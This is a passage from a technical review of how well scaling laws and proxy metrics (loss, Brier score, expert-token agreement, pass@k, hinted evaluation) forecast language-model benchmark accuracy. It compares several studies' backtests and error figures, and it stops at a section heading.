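Krajewski and colleagues also conclude that practitioners can choose a proxy by "computational convenience or availability rather than predictive accuracy", which conflicts with the three-proxy comparison. Their evidence is that an S-shaped function of almost any proxy fits accuracy with an R² above 0.95. The proxies they tried were the log-likelihood of the right answer, a normalised version of it, the Brier score and the loss on several collections of text.

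This test is much easier than a forecast. The researchers plotted each proxy against accuracy for models whose results they already had. Those models shared one training recipe and differed mainly in size and amount of training, so any two scores that improve steadily with compute will follow each other closely. In the ten-step example, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variance but still put the 50% mark 35 times too low. The researchers' list of predictors also includes accuracy without length adjustment, which predicts length-adjusted accuracy on ARC Easy with an R² of 0.996. Because a pass-or-fail score does this well, the test cannot show which continuous score to extrapolate.

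The high R² values also hide differences in error. On SciQ, the R² values are close, at 0.994 for the Brier score and 0.978 for normalised NLL, but the typical errors are 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. By comparison, the direct power law's forecasts for the larger models on SciQ were off by only 0.5 points.

The researchers also used accuracy on a single MMLU subject to predict accuracy on MMLU as a whole, and some subjects failed as predictors. The R² ranged from 0.99 for sociology to zero for professional law.

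The larger gap in the argument is in the step from compute to the proxy. Krajewski and colleagues assume that the choice of proxy makes no difference there, citing work by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues that showed a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. This is a good reason to treat the losses on two collections of web text as interchangeable, but a weaker reason to extend the assumption to the Brier score, which also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

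The researchers then used only NLL in their two-stage forecasts, so they didn't measure how much another proxy would have changed the result. Bhagia and colleagues measured this effect and found errors between 0.7% and 20.2% on the same benchmark. The Apple data support only the narrower claim that many proxies can be converted to accuracy with an error of one or two points, within one training recipe and over a range of compute that a developer has already covered.

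### Eighty proxies from an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues looked for better proxies for hard reasoning tasks, on which a small model may give no correct answers. They reasoned that such a model might still predict many of the steps in a correct solution. Their 80 proxies therefore measure how well the model's predictions match an expert's solution, token by token. In most of their experiments, the expert is a stronger language model.

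Ten basic scores measure the match. Four of them record whether the expert's token is among the model's 1, 2, 3 or 5 most likely choices. The others are the token's NLL, its rank, one divided by its rank, the spread of the model's probabilities (its entropy), and two measures of how strongly the model prefers a different token. Each proxy is a weighted average of one such score:

proxy = sum of (weight × score) over the tokens ÷ sum of the weights

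Each of the eight weightings either treats all tokens alike or emphasises certain kinds, such as rare tokens, tokens the model is uncertain about, or tokens where the model and the expert disagree.

The weighting can matter as much as the score. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first two are its most likely choices. An unweighted average gives agreement of 2/3, or 0.67. Weighting each token by its probability gives 1.5 / 1.6, or 0.94, while weighting it by one minus its probability gives 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.36.

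*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* introduced an earlier method, rBridge, that also uses an expert's reasoning. It weights the small model's NLL at each token by the probability the expert model gave that token, so tokens the expert was sure about count more than arbitrary choices of wording. Patel and colleagues need only the expert's text, whereas rBridge also needs the expert's probabilities, which many companies do not publish and a human expert cannot supply.

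They first tested how well the proxies rank 18 existing reasoning models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. In each round, they selected a proxy using four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

| Score used for the ranking | Mean rank correlation with accuracy |
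|---|---|
| Learned combination of all 80 proxies | 0.81 |
| Combination of three proxies | 0.78 |
| Best single proxy | 0.54 |
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |

The single proxy scores lower here than the 0.62 it reached when the researchers chose it after seeing all the results. The loss does badly, probably because the models come from different families and had different post-training. Post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting web pages.

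However, the learned combination had an advantage in this comparison. It could be fitted to actual benchmark results for about 11 of the 18 models it later ranked, while the loss used no results. Models that do well on one hard reasoning test often do well on another, so some of the 0.81 may come from identifying generally strong models. When the combination was learned from only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models were available.

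In their second test, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of the 25 DataDecide datasets would give 1-billion-parameter models the highest accuracy. The best proxy reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. The proxy also beat rBridge at almost every level of compute, although they had reproduced that method with Llama 3.3 as the expert model instead of GPT-4o, which its developers had used. Patel and colleagues appear to have picked the best proxy after seeing how all 80 performed, which tends to overstate how well it predicts.

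A different proxy did best in each test. For ranking finished models, the proxy selected most often measured how often the model's top prediction matched the expert's token, with more weight on rare tokens. For ranking datasets, the best proxy measured how often the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens.

### An eighteenfold extrapolation

The third test, the closest to a forecast of accuracy, follows one model, OLMo-3-7B, through pretraining. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. They compared predictions from one of their own proxies, from the loss on web text, and from compute alone. For each benchmark, they chose the proxy that did best at predicting the later part of the fitting period from the earlier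 part.

The table shows each forecast's error in percentage points, with the smallest in bold. The "Top 5" proxy measures how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices.

| Benchmark | Selected proxy and weighting | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top 5, equal weights | **0.3** | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | Top 5, uncertain tokens | 3.7 | 11.1 | **3.4** |
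| SocialIQA | Top 3, rare tokens | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | Top 2, rare tokens | **1.0** | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Top 3, disagreement with expert | **2.2** | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | Top 3, probable tokens | 4.9 | **0.1** | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top 1, rare tokens | **0.4** | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | Top 2, common tokens | **0.1** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Top 1, uncertain tokens | 6.9 | 8.6 | **0.0** |
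| PIQA | 1 ÷ rank, probable tokens | 2.9 | **2.5** | 6.8 |
| Mean | – | **2.4** | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The selected proxies have less than half the average error of the other two predictors, loss and compute, mainly because none of their errors is very large. Their largest error is 6.9 points, while loss and compute are each off by about 13 points on one benchmark. However, the proxies are the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, with loss most accurate on three and compute on two.

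The procedure selected a different proxy for every benchmark, so the table doesn't give forecasters a single score to use next time. Patel and colleagues write, "No single proxy metric dominates across all settings." They add that the best choice may also depend on details such as the length of the fitting period, which they did not test systematically.

Each number in the table is also the miss from a single forecast, for one model at one checkpoint, so a miss of 0.0 or 0.1 points could easily be luck. Using ten benchmarks reduces this risk somewhat, but they all measure the same training run. If that run behaved unusually between 80,000 and 1.4 million steps, it could have affected many of the forecasts at once.

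The researchers appear to have measured the proxy and the loss on the finished model, then converted both to accuracy with the fitted curves. The comparison between proxy and loss is therefore fair, but only the compute forecast could have been made in advance. To forecast accuracy at 80,000 steps from the proxy, someone would first have to predict the proxy's final value, which adds another error.

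Patel and colleagues tested that other step separately, on the six hard reasoning benchmarks. They used the first 350,000 steps of the same training run to predict the proxies' values at 1.3 million steps. The predictions missed by an average of 3% of the proxy's range over training. This shows that some of the 80 proxies are smooth enough to extrapolate about fourfold. But the procedure had chosen them because they extrapolated well, and the researchers did not predict the model's accuracy on those benchmarks.

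### How far the two studies conflict

Krajewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of proxy is unlikely to limit a forecast, while Patel and colleagues find that a better choice more than halves the error. Much of the disagreement comes from the models they compared. In Krajewski and colleagues' experiments at Apple, the larger models were better-trained versions of the smaller ones, so nearly every score ranked them in the same order. Patel and colleagues' 18 reasoning models differed in design, training data and later training. A loss that tracks accuracy almost perfectly within one family can rank such a mixed group poorly.

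The two studies can be compared more closely on HellaSwag, where both related accuracy to the loss on web text from FineWeb. In Krajewski and colleagues' study at Apple, the typical error was 0.2 points and the R² was 0.9997. In Patel and colleagues' study of an OLMo training run, the curve also fit well within the fitting period, with an R² above 0.9, but its prediction for the end of training missed by 9.4 points. The prediction from the expert-based proxy missed by 0.3 points. The studies used different curves, and the Apple study compared finished models while the OLMo study compared checkpoints of a single model. The most important difference, though, is probably that the Apple study measured error on the same models used to fit the curve, while the OLMo study made predictions well beyond the fitting period. The Apple result therefore gives no reason to expect that the loss would have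 produced accurate predictions that far beyond the fitted data.

The studies also disagree about how well compute predicts benchmark scores. On the five benchmarks both tests used (HellaSwag, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, PIQA and Winogrande), Apple's direct power law missed by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The compute-based curve in the OLMo experiment missed by 1.8 to 10.5 points and did worse on all five. But it extrapolated almost three times as far, from an early part of one training run, and used a different formula. The fairest comparison would test Apple's formula and the 80 proxies on the same models over the same distance, but nobody has done this yet.

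## Forecasts for tasks that small models almost never solve

The Apple researchers left models that scored close to chance out of their fits. A forecaster cannot do that when every available model scores near zero, and such scores barely constrain a curve. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP solves 1 problem in 1,000 and a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP solves 2. A straight line through the log-odds reaches 50% at about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the second model solves 4 problems instead, the line reaches 50% at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% could easily solve 2 problems on one run of the test and 4 on the next, so luck alone can change the forecast by a factor of 100,000.

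van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a real example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the score of the version with 32 billion parameters. The curve predicted nearly 100%, but the model scored 12%, a miss of 88.2 percentage points.

Chance probably explains much of this. In another experiment, the researchers gave the same two small models more than 4,000 attempts at each problem, and the models succeeded 0.18% and 0.67% of the time. An S-shaped curve through those rates would predict a success rate of roughly 20% for the large model. The failed forecast relied on only ten attempts at each of 60 problems, and the smallest model would succeed about once in those 600 attempts on average. If it happened never to succeed, the fitted curve could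 be almost arbitrarily steep.

A continuous proxy alone does not solve the problem. Delphi is a series of open models that the Marin team trained with a single recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to the description published with one of them, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% before training it, from models that used 300 times less compute. But pass-or-fail scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP.

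van Adrichem and colleagues tried a two-stage forecast of Delphi's accuracy on GSM8K, with the bits per byte of the worked solutions as the proxy. When they used only the smaller models, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and missed the largest model by 16 to 24 points. Bits per byte improved smoothly, but the second curve had to convert it to accuracy, and all the accuracies available for fitting that curve were near zero.

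The Marin team avoids this by fitting the second curve to stronger models from other developers, but that can't be done for an ability that no existing model has. Even with stronger models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that small errors in predicted bits per byte caused large errors in predicted accuracy, because the largest Delphi model lies near the steepest part of the curve.

### Many attempts at each problem

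One remedy is to measure the success rate more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model attempt each problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Their method, PassUntil, then divides the successes by the attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 2,500 scores 0.04%. They fitted

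−ln(success rate) = c / N^α

where N is the number of parameters. This is the Apple researchers' formula with parameters in place of compute. Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Benchmark | Actual success rate | One curve for the average | A separate curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
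| HumanEval, models trained on code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative error of 0.05%, is the best of these four results. On Emoji Movie, the separate curves missed by 19% and did worse than the single curve. The target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. For problems that the small models almost never solved, the researchers estimated success from the loss on the reference answer, so the separate curves partly depend on a second proxy.

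A finer measurement did not make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns, success accelerated relative to the formula. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, which left gaps in the data. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the whole chain, so the chain's improvement slows relative to the formula or at best matches it.

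The method takes more computation as success becomes rarer, because a success rate of one in 100,000 means about 100,000 attempts per success. It also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model can succeed by guessing.

A forecaster can instead extrapolate pass@k, which is larger than the single-attempt success rate, but the choice of k changes the forecast. In their study of Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted

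−ln(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

separately for each k. On GSM8K, E was about 2 for k = 1, which means that no amount of compute could raise single-attempt accuracy above e^(−2), or 14%. The largest Delphi model, trained on different data, scores 25.9%. For k = 10,000, E was zero and the ceiling disappeared. The exponent α rose from 0.12 to 0.38, so halving the part of the score that compute can reduce would take about 300 times as much compute at k = 1 but only about six times as much at k = 10,000. The models and problems were the same in both cases.

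A larger k did not improve the backtests. For k = 1 and k = 100, the relative error levelled off at about 10%. For k = 10,000, it levelled off at a higher value, and only when the fit included models closer to the target's compute. The relative error for k = 10,000 is partly inflated because −ln(pass@k) is close to zero when a model solves nearly every problem at least once.

Measuring pass@k for a large k takes many attempts per problem, so Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate it from fewer. The common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. They fit a distribution of success rates across problems and use more of the attempts on the hardest ones. On three datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, this came closest to the true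 values. It also improved on the method from Schaeffer and colleagues' work on repeated attempts, which consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

The method can also help estimate how often a model will show rare harmful behaviour. But it predicts how the same model will do with more attempts, so a forecaster still needs another curve to predict a larger model's score. Kazdan and colleagues could not check the method on success rates below about one in 10,000.

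### Extra training on the task

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, can raise a score above zero in models that would otherwise fail. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after fine-tuning, accuracy starts to rise in weaker models, and that more examples move the starting point further. They describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, then rising in a straight line:

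accuracy = B + A × max(threshold − loss, 0)

threshold = k × (ln D)^α + c

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. To predict where accuracy will start to rise without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the start of the rise up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

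Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that accuracy would start to rise when the loss fell by another 0.15, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, the 0.1 tolerance in loss would correspond to more than a doubling in model size. They could not check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed.

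### Partial solutions as hints

van Adrichem and colleagues have since extended the range on GSM8K from about fourfold to a thousandfold. They also predict accuracy itself, whereas Snell and colleagues predict only where it starts to rise. Their method makes a test easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They give help in three ways:

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution. H is the fraction shown.
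- **Masking** shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. H is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model with a stronger "teacher" model at every token. It adds H times the teacher's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) to the model's own. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had the solution in its prompt.

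The solutions shown as hints stop before the final answer, so a model can't copy it. Without hints, Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%.

The researchers fit a single formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

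C is the logarithm (base 10) of compute or of the number of parameters. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, F and L set its lower end, and the βs are fitted constants. The formula assumes that help and scale substitute for each other at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, for example, adding 1/3 to H has the same effect as training with ten times as much compute. If this assumption holds, testing small models with hints shows the part of the curve that larger models will reach without hints. To make the forecast, the researchers enter the larger model's C and set H to zero.

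The tests covered Delphi and four families of post-trained models, using GSM8K, AIME and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an S-shaped curve fitted to the ordinary scores. In the Qwen2.5 example, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts missed by 3.0 points instead of 88.2. For Delphi, logit mixing with models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points.

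On Delphi, the direction of the ordinary curve's error depends on which models the researchers used to fit it. When they used only the three smallest models, which had at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the curve overshot, as noted in the caption of the paper's opening figure. When they used all the models up to 10²⁰ FLOP, which added a few more scores near zero, the curve was 13 points too low. The abstract reports this second error, so it and the caption seem to contradict each other but describe different fits. Even with models up to 10²² FLOP, the curve was still 12 points too low.

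The ordinary curve is a weak baseline on such data. A stronger one treats pass@k as a kind of hint, with H as the base-2 logarithm of k, and fits the same formula. This generally beat the ordinary curve but did worse than averaging masking and truncation. The researchers chose their formula after looking at complete model families, including the large models they later predicted, so the backtests are somewhat easier than a real forecast.

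### How the kind of help changes the forecast

A hinted score is also a proxy metric, and different hints lead to different forecasts. When the target Delphi model had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, masking alone gave forecasts that were far too low, and truncation gave forecasts that were far too high. Their average did well because the errors had opposite signs, but a forecaster could not rely on that for a new benchmark. Truncation also gives little information about weak models, since Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution.

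To improve forecasts, hints must also separate models that score the same without them. As a check, the researchers simulated a test that gives the model the right answer with probability H. A model with ordinary accuracy a scores H + (1 − H)a on this test, so all models with an ordinary accuracy of zero score H. Their scores rise smoothly with H but add nothing to the forecast.

Logit mixing can reverse the models' ranking. On AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models were less confident, so the same amount of teacher input influenced them more. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely removed the reversal and lowered the error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. However, the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

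Random variation between training runs also affected the forecasts. The Delphi forecasts with logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to include in the fit. Most of the scores used in those fits were averages over three models trained with different seeds. With only one seed for each amount of compute, the mean error rose to 10.2 points. Averaging over seeds means repeating the small runs, which takes little compute compared with training the target model.

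### Ranking models that almost always fail

van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether proxies can rank models with nearly equal scores. They chose seven models with accuracies between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and another seven between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. They established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on HLE, then compared other rankings with it using Kendall's correlation. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

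Ranking the models by their NLL on the worked solutions gave a correlation of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. It put 14 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order on AIME and 10 on HLE, where it was no better than guessing. One attempt per problem with a truncated solution as a hint did about as well as five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on HLE. When the hint was a masked solution, an attempt on AIME was no better than an ordinary one.

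Likelihoods worked much better in a study of coding agents, which use software tools over many steps. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well the post-trained versions of ten base models would repair real software. Base models almost never complete such tasks, so the researchers took successful runs by stronger agents and found the first code change in each that made the software pass its tests. The base models' bits per byte on that change had a rank correlation of 0.964 with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks. Averaging over every step of the run gave 0.915, and the base models' HumanEval results had a correlation of −0.394.

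The contrast with HLE may arise because the ten base models differ widely, while the seven HLE models are within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Yu and colleagues also scored only the decisive action, whereas the NLL of a full solution includes many tokens that have little to do with whether the model can solve the problem.

Pass@k and average accuracy can also rank models differently. On AIME, they ranked the seven models in the same order for every k up to 50. On HLE, they agreed on the order of 17 of the 21 pairs of models at k = 5 but only 11 at k = 50, and the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.62 to 0.05. Van Adrichem and colleagues infer that the models have no single capability ordering on HLE.

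Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the target metric. Suppose one model always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first has twice the average accuracy, but its pass@50 is only 2%, compared with 39% for the second. Someone who can check many attempts would prefer the second model, unlike someone who needs a reliable answer.

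The HLE results are weaker evidence that the models have no common order of capability, because the scores are so low that they may mostly reflect lucky guesses and grading errors. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 2.4% on HLE, slightly below the 2.6% of the version with 1.5 billion, while the same two models scored 13.3% and 0.7% on AIME. The researchers removed multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but a model can still guess a short numerical answer, and guessing many different ones can raise its pass@50 score. The two rankings could therefore disagree because neither measures much capability at this level, even if the models have a clear order on questions they can partly solve.

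## Pretraining loss as a predictor, and jumps that continuous scoring does not remove

Forecasters can use pretraining loss when task scores are near zero, because every language model has a loss whether or not it can do the task. Several research teams have found that loss predicts test results well. If two models are trained on text from the same dataset and reach the same loss, they tend to have the same abilities, even if one is large and the other is small but trained on far more text. A two-stage forecast could therefore use loss as the proxy.

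### The case for loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They related a model's loss on C4 text to its average error rate on a set of tests with

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The formula p^L from the mirage argument is a special case, in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer.

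Researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error rate of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tests. The prediction missed by 0.05% of the true error rate for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb. Single tests were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, the misses ranged from 26% to 82%. If a model's true error rate is 30%, a miss of 82% means a forecast of about 5% or 55%. Averaging smooths out the irregularities of single tests, but this doesn't help forecasters who care about one ability.

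The 0.05% error also depended on a single model. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model (1.4 billion parameters) out of the second curve, the error rose to 10.6%. Predicting the loss itself took much less compute, because small models were enough.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and scored checkpoints on 12 tests, six in each language. When they plotted each test's scores against compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tests. When they plotted the scores against training loss instead, the sizes fell on one curve. The rank correlation between loss and score was about −0.95 or stronger on ten of the tests, and −0.80 and −0.83 on the other two. A further 28 models, each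 trained from scratch on a different combination of size and amount of text, showed the same pattern.

To find out what can shift such a curve, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one ingredient of training at a time and fitted

loss on test answers = K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. Even replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which works quite differently, barely moved the curve. Changing the training data moved it a lot.

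Their test score is the loss on the right answer, which does not count the wrong options. The Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet the formula fitted that test as closely as it fitted the others. The study therefore supports the claim that models with equal pretraining loss give the right answer equal probability. The evidence on accuracy comes from Du and colleagues.

The curve relating pretraining loss to answer loss can also be steep. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Mamba models with 368 and 421 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The larger model's loss was only 0.08 lower on FineWeb-Edu text (2.90 versus 2.98), but 1.12 lower on MMLU answers (2.14 versus 3.26). Llama models of about the same sizes showed a similar drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A forecaster who gets the pretraining loss wrong by 0.08 could therefore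 get the MMLU answer loss wrong by more than 1.

### Loss on which text?

A model's pretraining loss differs from one text to another. The table compares two of the 421-million-parameter Mamba models from the same study. One was trained on a version of The Pile, a mixed collection that includes computer code, and the other on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages. Lower values are better throughout.

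| Loss on | Model trained on The Pile | Model trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Text from The Pile | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| Text from C4 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| Text from FineWeb-Edu | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| HellaSwag answers | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| MMLU answers | 4.51 | 5.04 |

Each model has much lower loss than the other on the kind of text it was trained on, but their loss is equal on FineWeb-Edu, which is new to both. Despite this equal loss, the C4 model does better on HellaSwag and the Pile model does better on MMLU.

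Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training collections are not comparable, and suggest measuring all models on one public text. But the choice of text can change which training data looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published and plotted them against loss on two different texts, C4 and a collection of computer code called 100 Programming Languages.

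On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, which models looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. At the same loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4, but at the same loss on code, the C4 models scored higher. The change on HellaSwag was smaller. The two groups followed the same curve with loss on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed far ahead with loss on code.

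An invented example shows how this can happen when no test score changes. Suppose that each dataset has a small and a large model:

| Model | CoQA score | Loss on C4 text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, small | 20% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| RedPajama, large | 40% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| C4, small | 20% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| C4, large | 40% | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The C4 models have lower losses on C4 text because they were trained on that kind of text. The large RedPajama model reaches 40% on CoQA with a loss of 2.9, while the C4 models need a loss of 2.7, so RedPajama seems to give more ability for the same loss. The C4 models have higher losses on code because C4, unlike RedPajama, contains very little of it. The small RedPajama model and the large C4 model both have a loss of 2.0 on code, but the first scores 20% on CoQA and the second 40%. At that loss, C4 seems to be the better training data.

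If the two small models used the same compute, and the two large ones did too, neither dataset is better in this example, because each gives 20% at the smaller budget and 40% at the larger. The reversal comes from comparing models at equal loss, but a developer choosing a dataset wants to compare them at equal compute.

This limits the error for a forecaster who keeps the training data fixed. Measuring loss on a different text then changes the loss values in both the first curve, from compute to loss, and the second, so the final forecast stays nearly the same if both curves fit well. The risk is greatest for a forecaster who fits the second curve to one developer's models and applies it to another's, because companies train on different data and rarely disclose it.

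Loss is therefore a family of metrics that differ in the text they are computed on and how they are normalized for length. Forecasters who replace other scores with loss still have to choose which version to use.

### Tasks without a usable trend

The re-analysis also covered all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run, including the 29 they had left out of their average. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* distinguishes five kinds of failure:

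- Scores got worse as loss fell.
- Scores changed direction at least once.
- Scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Scores showed no trend at all.
- Scores stayed low and then rose along an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The 39% applies to this set of tests and models, and could be quite different for others. The sorting seems to rely on judgement of the plots, with no numerical cutoff. Many of the tests were also probably too hard for such small models. To avoid this problem, Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. Their filter still let through at least one irregular test, CommonsenseQA, on which scores changed direction as loss fell.

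Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints and compared the DataDecide and Gadre models on the tests the two projects shared. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models but not in the Gadre models. The projects had used different evaluation programs, one of which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend only in the Gadre models, because the DataDecide models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. The researchers excluded a third test, SocialIQA, because one of the programs had shipped with wrong answers marked as correct. A trend can therefore fail to appear because of the test's format, the range of models or a faulty answer key, none of which has much to do with how abilities develop.

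### Tuning the small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) have since defended small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that many scaling laws fail at small sizes because researchers do not tune the small models well enough. Tuning means searching for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the model. The team fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

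| Configurations tried per model size | Resulting scaling law for loss |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Not yet reliable |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. Among randomly chosen configurations, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. With four random tries, the chance of missing that range every time is 72% (0.921⁴) for the smaller model and 27% (0.719⁴) for the larger. Light tuning therefore tends to make the smallest models look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the curve as well as adding noise. A full search is feasible at this size. Training text grows along with the model, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4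 million.

Even well-tuned scaling laws could not be extended very far. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor that loss approaches. Uncertainty about the floor also affected a comparison between two ways of arranging a transformer's layers, pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same floor, but if each had its own, post-norm eventually overtook it at sizes beyond those tested. The data were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

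The 2026 paper supports predicting loss, at least over moderate distances, and comparing model designs that share the same training data. For the link between loss and ability, it relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which agreed with a check on a few simple tests. If equal loss means equal ability, a design that reaches every loss with less compute does the same for every ability. A developer can therefore choose that design without knowing what those abilities will be, but a forecaster needs to know. Lourie and colleagues accept that laws for task scores remain unreliable and that changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability.

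Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain most of the 28 irregular tests. If training settings do not shift the curve from loss to ability, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the same curve. Better tuning would move the model along that curve but would not straighten a bend in it.

### Thresholds in loss

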